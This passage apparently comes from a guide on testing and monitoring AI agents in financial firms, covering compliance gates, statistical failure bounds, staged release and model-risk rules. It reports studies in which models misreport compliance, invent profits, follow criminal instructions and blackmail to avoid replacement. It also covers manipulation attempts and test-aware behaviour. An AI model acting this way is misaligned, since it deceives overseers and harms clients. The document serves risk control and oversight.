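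When Li and colleagues had each model judge its own runs afterwards, the 11 models with violations classified between 61% and 96% of those violations as unethical. The ability to identify a violation was evidently not enough to make a model follow the rule.

### Current models in front of a gate

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the arrangement this reference describes because it puts a software gate behind the agent. Each model managed $100,000 in a simulated stock market and made 30 decisions over ten days. The gate rejected orders that broke rules on price ranges, resale, short selling or position size, or that the account couldn't cover.

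| Model | Orders the gate rejected | Sessions without any order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% |

The rejection rates are averages over completed sessions, and a session without orders counts as zero, so an agent can look safe because it rarely places orders. Excluding sessions without orders raises Astra's rate to about 15% and Claude Fable's to only about 13%, which reverses their ranking. Kimi K3 completed only 77% of its planned sessions, so its rate leaves out the other 23%.

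Some orders were rejected because the standard prompt left out facts such as how many shares the agent had bought that day. But supplying the full account details changed little, and the rejection rates were 7.8% for Astra and 12.3% for Claude Fable. In one run, the older DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a share had risen by 15.4%, more than the 10% its rules allowed in a day. It then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with all regulatory constraints. The gate blocked this and every other rejected order.

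Two smaller experiments had similar results. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), 16 models were told to protect a company's profitability, and 12 followed criminal instructions in at least half of the runs. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) had four models act as a company's financial manager, under threat of dismissal after repeated losses. All four reported profits correctly in good years but sometimes reported an invented profit in loss years.

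People break rules too, so an agent's violation rate can be compared with theirs as well as with zero. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), seven AI systems never endorsed a fraudulent investment, while human advisers did so in 13% to 14% of cases. Under pressure from a keen investor, the humans withheld warnings two to four times as often as the AI systems. However, the humans were not professionals, and the experiment tested only advice, with no target for the adviser to meet. To find out whether an agent is safer than its own underwriters, a firm has to test both on the same cases.

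### Attempts to mislead the agent

Outsiders can also try to make an agent break a rule. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 856 such attempts each, across 31 simulated financial workflows. An attempt counted as successful only if the system's records showed a violation. The success rate was 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 50% for Qwen3-Max.

Insurance had the highest rate for only three of the ten models, so the results don't support the paper's description of it as the most vulnerable area for most models. Its average across models was 34%, just above risk management at 33%, and both Claude models were around 5%. The categories are also imprecise, since the appendix lists automated review of insurance claims under credit. The finding that credit decisions were harder to manipulate, with an average of about 17%, is better supported. Yang and colleagues attribute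 this to clear numerical criteria, which leave less to the agent's discretion.

### From clean runs to a failure rate

A clean test doesn't show that the violation rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

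After 3,000 runs without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.1%. An insurer whose agent makes 10,000 decisions a day could therefore still have ten violations a day. To show that the agent will average fewer than one violation a year, over 3.65 million decisions, the insurer would need about 11 million clean runs. If the test finds a single violation, the bound rises to 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, and the insurer would need about 17 million runs.

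Eleven million runs equal three years of operation at full volume without a violation. The same relationship holds for any firm, because a period without violations is compatible with an average of up to three in every later period of the same length. For example, a reinsurer that writes 400 treaties without a violation in its first year can't rule out an average of three violations a year after that.

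Testing the agent and the gate separately takes far fewer runs than testing them together. Suppose the agent proposes no violations in 3,000 runs, and the gate blocks all of 3,000 deliberately faulty proposals. We can then be 95% confident that the agent proposes a violation at most once in 1,000 decisions, and 95% confident that the gate misses at most one faulty proposal in 1,000. Both bounds hold with at least 90% confidence, and together they imply at most one violation gets through in a million decisions, or about four a year. Showing the same rate by testing the agent and gate together would take three million runs. The calculation fails if the gate relies on a figure that the agent has misread.

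### Why the runs are rarely independent

Testers often write a few dozen scenarios and run each one many times. If the agent understands a scenario, it will probably pass nearly every run of it, so the 75th run adds little information. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between runs of the same scenario. With m runs of each scenario, n runs are worth roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. This is only a rough guide for rare events, but it shows the scale of the problem for 3,000 clean runs made up of 40 scenarios with 75 runs each:

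| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper bound | Possible violations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1,724 | 0.17% | 17 |
| 0.1 | 357 | 0.84% | 84 |
| 1 | 40 | 7.2% | 720 |

Li and colleagues applied the most cautious approach to Claude Opus 4.7. Its 80 clean runs came from 40 scenarios with two versions each, so they counted the runs as 40 observations and reported an upper bound of 8.81%. This is higher than the 7.2% in the table because they used a two-sided interval.

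Live decisions are also correlated. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gave three language models 300 shares each, varied the recent price change, and showed them the same headline. All three sold all their shares. They also sold everything every time they were shown a fake press release that had wiped $2.2 billion off a company's market value in 2000. Without a headline, the models reacted differently from one another to the same price changes. A test on ordinary days could therefore suggest that agents from three vendors act independently, even though a single false report would make them all sell at once.

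Even when runs are independent, their results apply only to the conditions tested. In the first ten periods of Ling and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 made 30 portfolio decisions across all three repetitions without a violation. The formula gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the violation rate for those decisions, but after the target rose, the rate was 100%. Before a firm applies a bound to live operation, it has to check that the test included the targets, market conditions and levels of headroom that the agent will meet.

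### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues had models judge whether records of conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Both models and people recognised tests more easily when the record showed an agent at work.

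A model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 could use blackmail to avoid being replaced at an invented company. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the beliefs weren't randomly assigned. The effect could also go the other way in some tests, if a model treats an obviously artificial company as a game and breaks rules that it would follow in real use.

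Luo and colleagues found a related problem in test data. They had models look for market manipulation in trading records where the account names revealed each trader's role. When they replaced these names with neutral ones and kept the trades the same, the models' detection scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. The original scores had depended partly on names that a real manipulator would not use.

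A firm can reduce both problems by testing on its own past cases, using the original documents with their spelling mistakes, rather than on invented scenarios. It can also compare the agent's proposals in tests with those it makes on similar live cases. A model's statement that it sees no sign of a test is weak evidence, since its written reasoning can omit what influenced it.

### Release in stages

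The most realistic test is shadow mode, in which people decide live cases as before and the agent's proposals go only to a log. A claims department with 10,000 decisions a day collects 3,000 proposals in a few hours. If they all come from the same storm, they are not independent tests, so a few weeks of varied claims are a better test than one busy day. A reinsurer with 400 treaties a year would need more than seven years to collect as many, so it has to rely more on past treaties, hard limits and human approval.

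In the next stage, a person approves every action. After that, the agent can act alone within a small limit, which the firm should set according to the loss it can afford. If ten wrong payments a day go undetected, the firm loses at most €3,000 a day with a limit of €300 per payment, but up to €200,000 with a limit of €20,000. The firm raises the limit only when the results justify it. In Britain, the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme supports firms that test AI in real markets. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables considered this scheme and the FCA's sandbox sufficient for testing.

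A new model version should go back to shadow mode, even if the vendor describes it as safer. Li and colleagues compared old and new versions in nine model families on the same scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. GPT's rate rose from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in version 5.5, and Grok's rose from 40.0% to 62.8%. Only these two changes were too large to attribute to chance. Running both versions on identical cases makes the comparison more precise, but the 95% interval for GPT's increase still ran from 5 to 26 percentage points. A test with 40 scenarios can therefore detect a large deterioration but would miss a small one.

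### Monitoring in use

The gate's refusals are the most useful warning, because they show what the agent is trying to do before any harm occurs. A firm that waits for refusals to rise gradually may react too late. In Ling and colleagues' portfolio experiment, seven of the eight models went from full compliance to violation rates of at least 90% within one phase. An alarm should therefore go off after a short run of refusals. The firm should also monitor the agent more closely whenever it changes the agent's target, as it would after changing the model.

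Language models that look for suspicious requests are of limited use because they miss many harmful requests and raise many false alarms. The best of three such guard models in *FinVault* detected 61.1% of the attempts to mislead an agent and flagged 29.9% of legitimate requests. If 10 of an insurer's 10,000 daily requests were fraudulent, a guard with these rates would catch about six of them and raise almost 3,000 false alarms. Another guard model, Llama Guard 3, flagged a larger share of legitimate requests (43.9%) than of harmful ones (37.4%).

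A trader's explanation can also make a monitor approve more bad orders. Luo and colleagues showed four models 128 orders that the gate had rejected and asked whether each was acceptable. Claude Fable wrongly approved 6.3% when it saw the rules, the account and the order, and 14.8% when it also saw the trader's explanation. With an explicit instruction to check the order, the figure fell to 1.6%. The other three models approved between 12% and 20%, and neither the explanation nor the instruction had a clear effect on them. Every order the models approved broke a limit on cash, holdings or leverage, which ordinary code can check without error.

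A simple statistical model may be a better monitor than a language model for patterns that no single rule captures. On five kinds of market manipulation, a logistic regression scored 89.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that were correct. The best language model scored 70.9. The regression had learned from 900 labelled examples, while the language models had none. A firm with a good record of past incidents can train a model in the same way.

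### What model-risk guidance requires

Bank supervisors have long expected banks to validate the models they use for decisions. The 2011 US guidance, SR 11-7, divided validation into examining a model's design, monitoring the model in use and comparing its results with actual outcomes. New guidance replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

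The new text still covers validation and monitoring, but not agents. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), from the regulator of national banks, says generative and agentic AI are too new and change too fast to be included. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the revised definition of a model also excludes deterministic, rule-based processes. A gate that only applies rules therefore also appears to fall outside the guidance, while a statistical capital model behind it remains covered. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism.

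A bank is still responsible for controlling its agents despite the exclusion. *SR 26-2 lands*, from the software vendor Roval AI, quotes a footnote that leaves the controls for excluded systems to the bank's own risk management. The agencies also plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

Britain's equivalent is supervisory statement SS1/23, published with the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). One of its five principles calls for independent validation, including regular reviews after a model enters use. The 2023 text doesn't mention agents, but it defines a model broadly enough to include many AI systems. Under the statement, banks should also consider the same treatment for complex rule-based methods that matter to their decisions, which could include a gate. Slides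 for the Bank of England's *MRM AI and ML Governance Review 2025* (2025) apply the statement to AI and machine learning and invite firms' views on whether it is sufficient.

The statement applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate capital with internal models, so it does not bind insurers. According to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, an April 2026 amendment extended the statement to the models these banks use in stress tests.

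Article 124 of Solvency II requires an EU insurer with an approved internal model to monitor the model's performance, review whether its specification is still appropriate and test its results against experience. The article covers the model that calculates the SCR, so it doesn't apply to an agent that only writes to brokers. But the validation must also assess whether the model's data are accurate, complete and appropriate. If an agent reads treaties and enters their terms into the model, the insurer has to validate how accurately the agent reads them.
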